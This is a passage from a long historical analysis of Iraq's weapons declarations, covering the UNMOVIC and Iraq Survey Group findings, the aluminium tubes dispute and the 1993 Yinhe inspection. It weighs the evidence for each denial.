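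The most promising evidence was buried at Al-Aziziyah, a firing range where Iraq said it had destroyed 157 bombs filled with biological agents. It said 100 had held botulinum toxin, 50 anthrax and 7 aflatoxin, another mold poison. UNSCOM dug there in 1997 and found three intact bombs and the remains of about 20 others, but stopped because unexploded munitions made digging dangerous. Iraq resumed digging in February 2003 and by early March had recovered eight complete bombs, two of them containing liquid, along with 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments. Some fragments had the black stripe or internal coating that Iraq had used for biological bombs. According to the Australian summary, UNMOVIC verified the destruction of 128 of the 157 bombs in 2003, leaving 29 unaccounted for.

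The excavated bomb fragments were much better evidence than another declaration, because a government that had kept the bombs could not have dug them up in pieces. Inspectors still had to be careful, since Iraq had moved wreckage before and the base plates of biological bombs looked the same as those of chemical ones. Tests had not yet confirmed what the bombs had contained. A photograph also showed biological bombs at an airbase in October 1991, months after Iraq said it had destroyed them all. The greatest limitation was that the excavation could show only how many bombs Iraq had destroyed, not how many it had made. Iraq had raised its figure for total production of this type of bomb, which it used for both chemical and biological agents, from 1,200 to 1,550. UNMOVIC therefore thought the excavation was unlikely to settle the issue.

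Iraq also proposed measuring what remained in the soil where it said it had dumped anthrax, the nerve agent VX and choline, an ingredient of VX. UNSCOM had already found live anthrax and breakdown products of VX at disposal sites, so the new tests were meant to establish how much Iraq had dumped. UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could measure this after 12 years. Even a good measurement would not have shown how much Iraq had produced.

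For VX, the quality mattered as well as the amount. Iraq said that it had made 1.5 tonnes in 1990, that the VX had quickly degraded, and that it had all been dumped the following summer. UNMOVIC wanted to know whether Iraq had learned to make a purer, more stable form that could last for years. Measuring the dumped VX would not have answered that. Laboratory tests had already failed to settle a related dispute over whether Iraq had ever put VX into missiles. Iraq said it had not, but in 1998 an analysis of destroyed missile warheads found traces of VX breakdown products. In a second round of tests, one laboratory found a substance in one sample that could have come from a nerve agent or possibly from detergent, and two others found no trace of nerve agent.

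All three proposals would have made it more certain how much Iraq had destroyed, but much of the doubt was about how much it had produced. To resolve that doubt, inspectors needed original records or reliable witnesses, which took time to find and check.

Iraq was partly responsible for the lack of time. It had refused to admit UNMOVIC for nearly three years, and its December declaration had offered almost no new evidence on the old weapons. Blix said on 7 March that Iraqi initiatives had accelerated since the end of January, but that steps taken three or four months after the resolution could not count as "immediate" cooperation. But UNMOVIC did not offer Council members its detailed list of what Iraq should do until that same day. Iraq had known the main open questions since 1999, but it had little chance to act on the new advice.

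Blix estimated that completing the key remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq cooperated actively. He was due to submit a plan for this work to the Council before the end of March, but the invasion began on 20 March.

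## What the Iraq Survey Group found about the destroyed weapons

The invasion gave the United States control of Iraq's weapons sites, its official files and most of its former leaders. David Kay, the Iraq Survey Group's first head, had led the nuclear inspection of June 1991 that alarmed Iraq into destroying its hidden weapons. In October 2003 he told Congress that his first three months of findings were only a snapshot (Kay 2003, *Statement on the Interim Progress Report*).

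A year later, the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), written for the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed making them. The group reached similar but less certain conclusions about biological weapons, and found no evidence that Iraq had kept its Scud missiles.

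The group's failure to find these weapons is more convincing because it worked for a government that had gone to war over them and badly wanted them found. Its findings about what Saddam Hussein meant to do later call for more caution, because they suited that government.

### Interviews, documents and searches

Prisoners provided much of the evidence. Interrogators gave former ministers written "homework" and compared the answers with captured documents. Some prisoners were very open, and a few incriminated themselves. But according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*, many expected to be prosecuted, and they tended to blame people who were dead or abroad or to repeat what their questioners already knew. The group also spoke to nearly 30 of about 60 key experts from the old chemical weapons programme. None admitted to working on such weapons after 1991 or knew of anyone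 who had.

The best single document was a letter from August 1995, just after Hussein Kamal defected. Husam Amin, who headed the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors, wrote to Saddam's son Qusay to list the secrets Kamal might reveal. According to *Biological Warfare*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's main report, the letter mentioned several undeclared activities but no existing chemical or biological weapons or banned missiles. Amin also wrote that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991, not in autumn 1990 as it had told the UN. He was warning his own side, so he had no reason to leave out a hidden arsenal that he knew about. The omission is much more likely if there was no arsenal, although the letter can't show what happened after 1995 or what others kept from him.

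The physical search was less thorough than the interviews. Iraq had at least 600,000 tons of conventional munitions, and looting and bombing had wrecked many of the depots. The survey group estimated that it had reviewed at most a tenth of the munitions. Its experts fully evaluated less than 0.25 percent of more than 10,000 weapons caches.

The Iraq Survey Group did concentrate on the most likely places. Before the war, analysts had identified 11 depots where Iraq seemed to be moving chemical weapons, and the one at Al-Musayyib had looked the most suspicious. After several visits, interviews with former staff and a review of documents, the group concluded that there had been no chemical weapons activity there. The search was therefore good evidence that Iraq had no arsenal ready for use in 2003, but it did little to show that no forgotten shells remained. The group did not rule out that a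 few large caches remained undiscovered.

### Chemical weapons

Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who supervised the destruction, told the group that he received a telephone order at the end of June 1991 to destroy every hidden chemical and biological munition within 48 hours. When he said this was impossible, his superior told him to use the air force and missile force. Bilal gathered colleagues from the main chemical weapons plant, Al Muthanna, and went to the places where Iraq had hidden the weapons.

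The Iraq Survey Group acknowledged that its heavy reliance on Bilal was a weakness. Other officials confirmed parts of his story, and earlier UN excavations supported some of it physically:

| What Iraq said it destroyed | What UNSCOM could confirm |
|---|---|
| 45 undeclared missile warheads, 20 chemical and 25 biological | Remains of 43 to 45 |
| 527 chemical bombs of the R-400 type | Remains consistent with that number |
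| 157 tonnes of phosphorus pentasulfide, an ingredient of VX | About that amount, by excavation |
| 1.5 tonnes of VX | Not the quantity |
| Empty bombs and rockets intended for chemical agents | Not confirmed |

The confirmed items matter more than their share of the total suggests. Bilal's team destroyed the warheads, the most valuable items on the list, and a government that wanted a secret reserve would probably have kept those first.

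The group could not resolve contradictory accounts of what happened to 550 artillery shells that Iraq said it had lost. The shells were filled with mustard, a blistering agent that would still have been highly toxic. Most officials said that they had burned by accident on a trailer near Karbala. But Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of military industry, said that an elite guard unit still had them in early 2003, and that a senior committee had decided to declare them just before the war. Another official remembered the committee discussing the shells but did not remember that they still existed.

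### The old shells that turned up later

The survey group began recovering old chemical munitions in May 2004. It counted 53 in an annex to its report, all apparently made before the 1991 Gulf War. Insurgents had tried to use one of them, a sarin shell, as a roadside bomb, probably because these shells were hard to tell from ordinary ones. The group warned that more would probably be found.

Many more chemical weapons turned up. In 2006 a declassified US Army intelligence summary put the total found at about 500. In October 2014 the *New York Times* reported that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011, also made before 1991. They included about 2,400 nerve-agent rockets buried at a former Republican Guard compound.

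These finds disprove the claim that Iraq had no chemical munitions left, but they don't show that it had kept an arsenal. Iraq had declared using about 100,000 chemical munitions against Iran, so 5,000 leftovers is about one for every 20 used. Armies that handle weapons on that scale lose track of some, and Iraq's records were poor. The survey group couldn't tell whether the munitions it recovered had been among those Iraq declared to the UN, or whether Iraq had tried to destroy them.

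The buried rockets are harder to explain as a record-keeping error, because someone chose to bury them. Burying them might have been a crude way to dispose of them or an attempt to hide them. But hidden rockets would have been of little use in a war if the army didn't know about them, and the group found no credible evidence that any field unit knew of plans to use chemical weapons in 2003.

### Biological weapons

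The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed all 25 biological warheads and at least 132 of the 157 bombs it had declared, slightly more than the 128 that UNMOVIC had verified. The remaining 25 bombs may never have existed. Bilal remembered destroying 133 or 134 at the site, and Iraqi officials and UN inspectors regarded 157 as a rough estimate.

The contents of each weapon were also uncertain. Iraq had declared that 5 of the warheads held anthrax and 16 held botulinum toxin. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, a senior Iraqi official later swapped the two numbers, contradicting three years of statements by the people who had filled and destroyed the warheads. Such a swap would change how much anthrax was accounted for, even if every warhead was gone.

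The group said only that Iraq had "probably" destroyed its remaining bulk agents. The group could not draw up a material balance because it did not know how much agent Iraq had made, put into weapons or poured away.

It did learn what had happened to some of the missing anthrax. Rihab Taha, who ran the bacterial weapons programme, said that in April 1991 her staff had taken anthrax and botulinum bacteria from the Al Hakam factory to a bungalow at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad. They were supposed to bring the material back for disposal, but instead they later deactivated it with chemicals and dumped it nearby. The site was within sight of a presidential palace and surrounded by the barracks of Saddam's Special Republican Guard. Iraq had never told the UN about this.

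UNMOVIC had therefore been right to doubt Iraq's account of the destruction at Al Hakam, but wrong to presume that the anthrax probably still existed. Nobody knows how much the staff dumped at Radwaniyah, so The Washington Times (2005) went a bit too far when it reported that the mystery of the missing anthrax appeared to be solved.

The survey group also found support for UNMOVIC's estimate that Iraq had made thousands of litres more anthrax than it declared. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, a former member of the programme said staff had made undeclared anthrax using about 550 kilograms of growth medium that Iraq had reported as lost. Another former researcher said production had continued until the day before the Gulf War began. The group could not confirm these accounts in further interviews, but thought there was only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any of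 the undeclared anthrax until 2003.

### What the anthrax genes could show

In early 2003, before the invasion, UN inspectors drew liquid from two of the bombs dug up at Al-Aziziyah, and it contained anthrax DNA. A laboratory then genotyped the DNA, comparing parts that differ from one strain to another. In November, eight months after the invasion, UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) stated that the anthrax was genetically identical to the strain Iraq said it had chosen for its weapons.

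The laboratory also tested anthrax that UNSCOM had collected in 1996 from the dump at Al Hakam. It was the same strain, and the laboratory could not distinguish it from the anthrax in the bombs.

The test matched the spores to the declared weapons strain, which makes a natural source very unlikely. Without that match, spores at the dump wouldn't prove that anyone poured out a weapon there, because anthrax can live in soil where infected animals have died. The match also supported Iraq's account of which strain it had put into these bombs.

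But the test could not measure quantities. If Iraq had dumped a hundred litres and kept ten thousand, the spores at Al Hakam would have had the same genes as if it had dumped everything. The result therefore had a high likelihood ratio for whether Iraq had destroyed weapons anthrax at these places, but a ratio close to 1 for whether it had destroyed all of it. UNMOVIC likewise said that the samples were consistent with Iraq's statements that it had destroyed some weapons and agents there, but that nobody could fully check the amounts.

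### Missiles

Missiles are easier to count than litres of bacteria because they have serial numbers. The Iraq Survey Group recovered Iraqi papers, apparently never shown to the UN, that traced each of the 819 Scuds the Soviet Union had supplied. One summary in the papers, marked "Declaration", gave the figures Iraq had reported to the UN, and another was marked "Facts".

The two did not agree. Officials seem to have compiled the declaration by interviewing more than 100 soldiers and others who said they had seen what happened to the missiles, instead of matching serial numbers. The survey group thought this method was prone to error and that Iraq should not have given the UN the result as its official position.

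The more accurate version accounted for 816 missiles and tried to explain the other three. One explanation shows how an innocent mix-up could look like a lie. A diary recorded that engine 878426 had flown in a test in December 1990, but pieces of that engine turned up among the missiles Iraq had destroyed in 1991, and forensic tests showed that it had never been fired. According to the papers, technicians had used the engine of one of the missing missiles for the test, which accounted for both the unfired wreckage and the missing missile.

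The evidence for the other two missiles was a part that inspectors saw in the debris in 1992 and a nozzle with a partly illegible number. Both were missing by 1996, and the group still considered the accounting for these two missiles incomplete. But Iraq had a credible explanation for 817 of the 819, and much better evidence than it ever had for anthrax. Interviews and other documents also suggested that it had kept no Scuds after 1991.

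Iraq did break the rules on new missiles. The Al Samoud 2 exceeded the range limit of 150 kilometres, and the survey group also found plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres and a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres. None of these four reached production, and only one reportedly got past the design stage. Iraq had also imported about 380 missile engines outside the UN's import controls, according to UNMOVIC.

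The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, a briefing on missiles, reports an allegation in Kay's interim report that until at least the end of 2001 Iraq had secretly kept the ability to make a propellant useful only for Scuds. UNMOVIC's inspectors had found no sign that Iraq was making this fuel. Both could be right, since Iraq could have kept the ability without using it.

### What was false in a largely true account

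Iraq's main claim was true. Iraq had destroyed nearly all its banned weapons in 1991 and had no usable arsenal in 2003. But it gave false dates, places and quantities, and left out activities it was obliged to declare.

| Subject | What Iraq told the UN | What the survey group heard or found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax production | Ended in 1990 | Continued until the day before the war in January 1991, according to a former researcher |
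| Botulinum toxin in bulk | Destroyed in July 1991 | Someone drove tanks of it around Baghdad on a truck until September or October |
| Seed stocks (bacteria for starting new batches) | Destroyed by the end of 1990 | Taha said she destroyed hers in early 1992, and another official kept some until 2003 |
| VX in bombs | Only a test of how well it kept in storage | Iraq dropped three VX bombs on Iran in 1988 |
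| R-400 chemical bombs | Accounted for, with no mention of use | Iraq used a small percentage against Shia rebels in March 1991 |
| Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard | Nothing | Staff had forgotten 10 tonnes of it, then burned it a month after the main destruction |

A material balance can be correct even when the explanation for it is wrong, as happened with the R-400 bombs. UN inspectors regarded the bombs as accounted for without knowing that Iraq had dropped some of them on its own people. The bombs were gone either way, but an official who told the whole truth would have had to confess to an atrocity.

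Iraq had also hidden a network of laboratories run by its intelligence service, where scientists tested poisons on people, causing deaths. These experiments apparently continued until the mid-1990s, and their purpose was probably assassination. The survey group found no evidence linking them to military weapons. It also found no mobile biological weapons factories, although Iraq's denials that it had any had been disbelieved as much as its other denials. Two suspicious trailers captured in 2003 were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

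### Whether Saddam meant to start again

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his banned weapons once sanctions ended, concentrating on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, and that he also hoped for a nuclear capability. The group found no written plan and no team of planners. It based its conclusion on what his subordinates had heard him say or had inferred.

Saddam's secretary wrote that Saddam told scientists in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds". According to Huwaysh, Saddam asked in 1999 how long it would take to build a production line for chemical weapons. Experts answered that mustard would take six months, and Saddam never followed up. The survey group estimated that by 2003 Iraq could have made large quantities of mustard within three to six months.

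Other evidence is weaker. Jafar Dhia Jafar, Saddam's former science adviser, expected him to restart all the programmes but had never heard him say so explicitly. Huwaysh also recalled Saddam telling officials that Iraq did not intend to go back to such weapons if the Security Council kept its promise to work for a Middle East free of them. That condition was unlikely to be met, so the remark left him free to go back to them or not. The group found no sign of interest in biological weapons at Saddam's level after the mid-1990s.

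Saddam probably wanted these weapons back, which justified continued monitoring. But Iraq's denial in 2003 was about whether it had weapons, not whether he wanted them, and it was nearly true.

### Why Iraq had so little proof

In April 1991, Amir al-Sa'adi, a senior weapons official, gathered the heads of Iraq's weapons programmes and drew up options for answering the UN. One was to declare everything and cooperate, which could have spared Iraq most of its later trouble. Hussein Kamal chose a mixture of other options, declaring some chemical weapons and missiles and hiding the biological and nuclear programmes completely. Most officials expected the inspectors to leave after a couple of months.

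When that proved wrong, Iraq destroyed the hidden weapons in a hurry and kept no proper record. Al-Sa'adi later told the Iraq Survey Group that this decision had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

The orders seem to have been confused from the start. Amin said Kamal decided in April to destroy the biological weapons, Taha said Kamal gave the order in early May, and Bilal said he received his own order at the end of June. The group could not establish whether the first order covered the weapons and bulk agents or only the cleaning of factories. Not everyone obeyed the orders. According to an UNSCOM document published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, some missile-making tools set aside for destruction were hidden instead, and at least three missiles survived that summer.

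Iraq still had technical documents on its weapons programmes when Kamal fled in 1995. A Special Republican Guard officer then spent nearly two days burning them and destroyed about a quarter. Someone had the idea of planting the rest at Kamal's chicken farm so that he would take the blame. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if someone had just thrown dirt over them. The papers were genuine, but the clumsy staging gave the inspectors another reason to distrust whatever Iraq handed over next.

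Taha's staff said they hadn't declared the dumping at Radwaniyah mainly because they were afraid to tell the regime they had left anthrax beside a presidential palace. It isn't clear how many of their superiors knew, so Iraqi leaders who insisted that the declaration was complete may have been repeating a lie their own scientists had told them.

Threats meant to produce honesty probably made this worse. In the 1990s Iraq made weapons scientists sign statements that they had no banned documents or equipment, on pain of death. In October 2002 Huwaysh held scientists personally responsible for anything inspectors might find. Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan then told a meeting of more than 400 scientists that they would face dire consequences if a discovery delayed the end of sanctions. A scientist who still had an old file, or knew of an old lie, would have been safer destroying the file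 or saying nothing than coming forward.

### The cheater's dilemma and the bluff

In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, combines many of these problems into one explanation. She argues that Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal when neither choice seemed likely to end the sanctions. Admitting more would prove that they had lied before and give the inspectors new reasons to keep looking, while denying everything would leave the gaps in their account and keep the sanctions in place.

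After Kamal fled, Iraq's new admissions and the papers from the farm led UNSCOM to conclude that senior leaders had organised the deception, and its inspections became more aggressive. The Iraq Survey Group wrote that Iraq learned to associate cooperation with more scrutiny, longer sanctions and the threat of war. The inspectors' reaction was reasonable, because a government that has just admitted to one hidden programme is more likely to have another. But it meant that Iraq gained little by telling the truth late.

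In a later seminar, Braut-Hegghammer drew on new Iraqi sources to argue that by 2002 any fresh admission of past deception would have strengthened the case for war. The sources show that officials disagreed about what to disclose and what to deny. She also argued that the regime found it much harder to make its subordinates cooperate with inspectors than outsiders realised. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a leader can't see whether subordinates carry out orders and the subordinates have their own reasons not to.

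A rival explanation is that Saddam was bluffing so that Iran, which Iraq had fought for eight years, would think he might still have chemical or biological weapons. Some evidence supports this. The survey group found that senior Iraqis considered Iran their main enemy, and a section of its report discusses weapons possession, "real or imagined", as a deterrent. In 2004 Saddam told the FBI agent who questioned him that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out.

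That could explain why he refused inspections for almost four years, but it does not explain very well what his government did in the last months before the war. A bluff aimed at Iran would have worked best if Iraq had kept the inspectors out or left its denials vague. Instead, Iraq denied having the weapons, let the inspectors in, began destroying its newest missiles and dug up old bombs to prove that it had destroyed them. Steve Coll's *The Achilles Trap* (2024), which draws on the regime's recordings, gives another reason why Saddam was reluctant to explain himself: he assumed that the CIA already knew he had no such weapons.

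Fear of Iran may well have made Saddam less willing to open up, but the cheater's dilemma explains more of what Iraq did. The Iraq Survey Group heard that in late 2002, weeks before the inspectors returned, Iraqi officials received orders to collect every document showing a mismatch between the munitions Iraq had made and those it had used or destroyed. The papers filled 16 boxes, which went to the intelligence service to be hidden or thrown away. This is hard to reconcile with a bluff, because a government that wanted others to suspect it of having missing weapons would have had no reason to hide evidence that some were missing. Hiding the papers makes more sense if Iraq wanted its declaration to look complete, even though they might have helped inspectors work out what had really happened.

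## Three other denials that proved true: aluminium tubes, the Yinhe and a Kara Sea earthquake

Iraq also told the truth when it denied restarting its nuclear programme, which had ended in 1991. The main evidence against it was an order for aluminium tubes. Iraq said they were for rockets, the CIA said they were for enriching uranium, and the argument lasted more than three years. Two earlier disputes, in which the accused government was also right, lasted less than three months each. One was about the cargo of a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, in 1993, and the other was about a tremor near a Russian nuclear test site in 1997.

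### Iraq's order for aluminium tubes

In March 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. That June, authorities in Jordan intercepted a shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges. A rotor is a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Operators can then draw off gas containing slightly more of the lighter uranium that a bomb needs.

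Suspicion was reasonable. Iraq had run a secret centrifuge programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and US intelligence had badly underestimated how far its nuclear work had got. UN rules restricted the sale of such tubes to Iraq because they could serve as centrifuge rotors. Iraq's buying agent also seems to have lied. According to a defence of the CIA's view quoted in National Review, the agent tried to get the seized tubes released by saying they were for race-car parts in Lebanon. But the same passage says sanctions barred Iraq from buying the tubes for any purpose. Someone smuggling rocket parts had as much reason to lie as someone smuggling centrifuge parts, so the false story was weak evidence of a nuclear programme.

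In October 2002 a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, from a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, describes how the agencies disagreed. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, told them that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, which made the CIA more confident. The Energy Department, which has most of the government's nuclear experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were more likely to be for rockets.

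All of them agreed that someone could build a centrifuge from the tubes. They could infer little from this about what Iraq wanted the tubes for, because a tube that works as a rotor may still be a strange choice for one.

### Size, alloy and number

The tubes had an outer diameter of 81 millimetres and an inner diameter of 74.4, so their walls were 3.3 millimetres thick. Iraq already had a rocket, the Nasser-81, with tubes of exactly these dimensions and the same alloy. It had copied the rocket from the Italian Medusa and declared the Nasser-81 tubes to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department circulated a detailed description of them in August 2001, two months after the seizure.

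The Army centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had never received this description and had not known the Nasser-81's dimensions. They had judged the new tubes' walls too thick for a rocket, although Iraq was already using tubes with walls just as thick. They had also thought the alloy was an unlikely choice for a rocket, but rocket makers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used it.

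The tubes had serious faults as rotors. The CIA compared them with two old centrifuge designs that used aluminium, one by Gernot Zippe and one by Jesse Beams. It thought Zippe's published design might allow walls of 1.0 to 2.8 millimetres, but the tubes' walls were 3.3 millimetres thick. According to Leading to War, a website critical of the case for the invasion, Energy Department experts consulted Zippe and concluded that the tubes did not match his design. The Beams design was a better match, since Iraq had worked on a version with walls more than 3 millimetres thick, but Beams had never got his centrifuge to work beyond a pilot plant.

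The tubes were also narrow. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that rotors of this diameter could enrich uranium, but Iraq's pre-Gulf War prototype, which had a carbon-fibre rotor, had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the aluminium machines to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, more than any country trying to get its first nuclear weapons had ever operated. That quantity would be much less unusual for an army that fires rockets in barrages.

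The CIA also had contractors spin the tubes to see whether they were strong enough. One survived 60,000 revolutions per minute. In January 2003, tests at higher speeds seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had not separated failures of the tubes from failures of the test equipment. The contractors then supplied corrected data, which the CIA took as proof that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Energy Department disagreed. Even a clear pass would have been weak evidence of Iraq's purpose, since a strong tube is useful in a rocket too.

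### Tolerances and the anodised coating

The best argument that the tubes were for centrifuges was the precision Iraq demanded. No manufacturer can make every tube exactly the same size, so a buyer specifies a tolerance, the range of sizes it will accept. In his February 2003 speech to the Security Council, Powell said Iraq's tolerances were far tighter than those for comparable American rockets. He also found it suspicious that some of the tubes had an anodised coating, a layer of oxide that protects aluminium from corrosion.

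The figures that Iraqi engineers used appear in the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a chapter of its 2004 report:

| Tube | Outer diameter accepted (mm) | Inner diameter accepted (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Italian rocket | 81.0 to 81.4 | 74.4 to 74.9 |
| Tubes Iraq imported from Germany in the late 1980s | 80.8 to 81.2 | 74.1 to 74.5 |
| Tubes Iraq tried to import after 2000 | 80.9 to 81.0 | 74.4 to 74.5 |
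| Tubes Iraq made itself by 2003 | 80.9 to 81.2 | 74.4 to 74.6 |

All four kinds of tube have the same basic size, but the permitted range for the outer diameter of the disputed tubes is only a quarter as wide as for Italy's Medusa rocket. The CIA could have learned this before the war. One of its officers suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications, but in early September 2002 the agency refused, saying it already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. Neither the CIA nor the DIA got the specifications until well after the invasion. These would have confirmed that the size was right for a rocket, but would also have made the tight tolerances look odder.

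The Energy Department explained the tolerances by noting that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy someone else's equipment, because they do not know which measurements matter. The department also pointed out that the tolerances made little sense for a centrifuge. They were looser than those Iraq had used for centrifuges before, and making the tubes into rotors would have required machining them again, wasting the precision Iraq was paying for.

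After the war, Iraqi engineers told the Iraq Survey Group much the same story. The Nasser-81 had about twice the scatter of Iraq's 122-millimetre rockets. In 2000 Huwaysh, the minister in charge of military industry, set up a committee to make it more accurate. The committee decided that the weight of the rocket bodies should vary by no more than 30 grams, and its lead designer tightened the tolerances on their diameters to achieve this. Some members admitted that many of the changes made no technical sense. Huwaysh wanted quick results, and tighter specifications made the committee look effective.

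Another specification had an even less technical origin. On one measure of how even the wall thickness was, the rocket needed a tolerance of about 0.1 millimetres, but the lead production engineer asked for 0.05 because he was afraid of having to pay for rejected tubes. Iraq often made engineers pay for failed projects, and the bill for thousands of tubes could have put him in prison.

The coating was meant to prevent corrosion. Iraq had stored the uncoated German tubes outdoors in stacks, and they had corroded. Huwaysh saw them in 1998 and was angry. Rocket engineers blamed pits in the metal for some of the rockets that exploded in flight. A Baghdad professor who studied the problem recommended ways to prevent it, and his advice led to the demands about coating and packing that looked suspicious abroad.

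### How the tube dispute ended

On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion began, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, spoke to the Security Council at the same meeting as Blix. He said that the tubes were not likely to have been for centrifuges, and that it was highly unlikely Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. Iraq had given the IAEA design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, which showed how the tolerances had changed since before 1987. This evidence was much stronger than a denial, because it would have been hard to forge years of muddled committee records that also agreed with interviews and with the tubes themselves.

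The Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq's rocket programme best explained the order. It interviewed the heads of the old nuclear and centrifuge programmes and people who had worked on the rocket, and none described any other use for the tubes. Mahdi al-Ubaydi, who had led the centrifuge programme, said he would have hesitated "a million times" before trying to change the size of a centrifuge. He is a fairly credible witness because he revealed in 2003 that he had kept centrifuge parts and documents hidden at his home throughout the 1990s.

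Some evidence still did not fit Iraq's explanation. In 2002 Iraq began making its own tubes, with looser tolerances, and stored them in ordinary wooden boxes or simply stacked them. The army approved them in January 2003, yet Iraq kept trying to buy the more precise ones through a Syrian company. Iraq had also falsely told the IAEA that rockets made with its old imported tubes met the new, tighter specifications. The survey group attributed the continued attempts to buy tubes to bureaucratic momentum, the cost of making them at home and fear of Huwaysh.

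That explanation is believable, and the alternative is harder to believe because Iraq already had 500 tons of solid aluminium shafts, 120 millimetres thick and of the same alloy. If it had wanted aluminium rotors, it could have made wider and better ones from these shafts instead of ordering tubes from abroad that happened to fit its rocket launchers.

The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied partly on reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which turned out to be based on forged documents. One of its analysts later admitted to the WMD Commission that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding the programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on both the tubes and the programme.

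The accusers never clearly withdrew the charge. David Albright (2003), an expert on nuclear proliferation, noted that Kay said little about the tubes when he presented the Iraq Survey Group's interim findings. Kay's few remarks contrasted sharply with his statements in September 2002. By March 2005 CIA analysts agreed that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but the agency had still not published a reassessment.

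### The trailers

The 2002 estimate also said Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. This claim came almost entirely from an Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball. The foreign intelligence service that questioned him did not allow the Americans direct access, but the DIA still circulated almost 100 reports of what he said. The WMD Commission later called him a fabricator. In April and May 2003, forces in Iraq found two trailers fitted with tanks and pipes, and the CIA and the DIA announced that these were the strongest evidence so far of a biological weapons programme. Iraqis said the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons, which artillery units use to measure the wind. The Iraq Survey Group agreed about the hydrogen and found the equipment impractical for growing bacteria, but its report came out 16 months after the announcement.

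### The Yinhe

In late July 1993 US intelligence reported that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. In an oral history excerpted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018), an American diplomat remembered this intelligence as "solid gold". It reached the White House in the president's daily intelligence briefing. According to the diplomat, the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, had already lost patience with China and insisted on doing something about the shipment.

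The US Navy shadowed the ship. Secretary of State Warren Christopher said, "We have reliable information that there are chemical weapons on board" (The Independent, *US cargo threat*). His claim went further than the intelligence, which was about ingredients for such weapons. China accused the United States of acting as a "self-appointed international policeman".

China's president, Jiang Zemin, told visiting members of the US Congress that the ship carried no such cargo. By then the Yinhe had been stuck in the Gulf for two weeks, and The Independent reported that China was offering to let someone check the cargo at Dubai. The offer was better evidence than the denial, because by making it, a government that knew the chemicals were on board would have risked public proof that its president had lied.

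The two sides agreed on an inspection at the Saudi port of Dammam. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993), Saudi officials were to direct the inspection, which was meant to find out whether the cargo included thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, an ingredient of nerve gas. American experts took part as technical advisers to the Saudis, and Chinese officials were also present.

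These terms suited both governments. China did not have to let the US Navy board its ship at sea, and the Americans could see the search for themselves. Saudi Arabia, a partner of the United States and a rival of Iran, had no reason to overlook weapons ingredients bound for Iran. Naming the two chemicals in advance also made clear what the inspectors had to look for, and made it harder for either side to argue afterwards about what would have counted as a violation.

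On 2 September a Chinese government spokesman announced that the inspectors had found none of the chemicals. The State Department replied that the search would take at least several more days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* (1993). The search ended two days later, and representatives of China, Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a statement that the two chemicals were not on board, about six weeks after the first intelligence report.

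The United States accepted the result but refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence. Some Americans still wondered whether the crew had dumped the chemicals. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* says that inspectors did not find the chemicals "either because they were dumped overboard or were never aboard". Dumping is possible but unlikely, because the US Navy was following the ship. James Lilley, a former US ambassador to China, thought his government had fallen into a Chinese trap and said, "We looked like a bunch of Keystone Kops." The intelligence may have been a deliberate deception or an ordinary mistake about which ship carried what.

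The broader suspicion had some basis, since the United States later imposed sanctions on people and front companies for supplying Iran with Chinese ingredients for chemical weapons. But the 1993 accusation was about one cargo, and it was wrong. The Wisconsin Project suggested that the embarrassment might make the United States reluctant to confront China again without conclusive evidence. If so, the mistake about the Yinhe made it easier for real shipments to get through.

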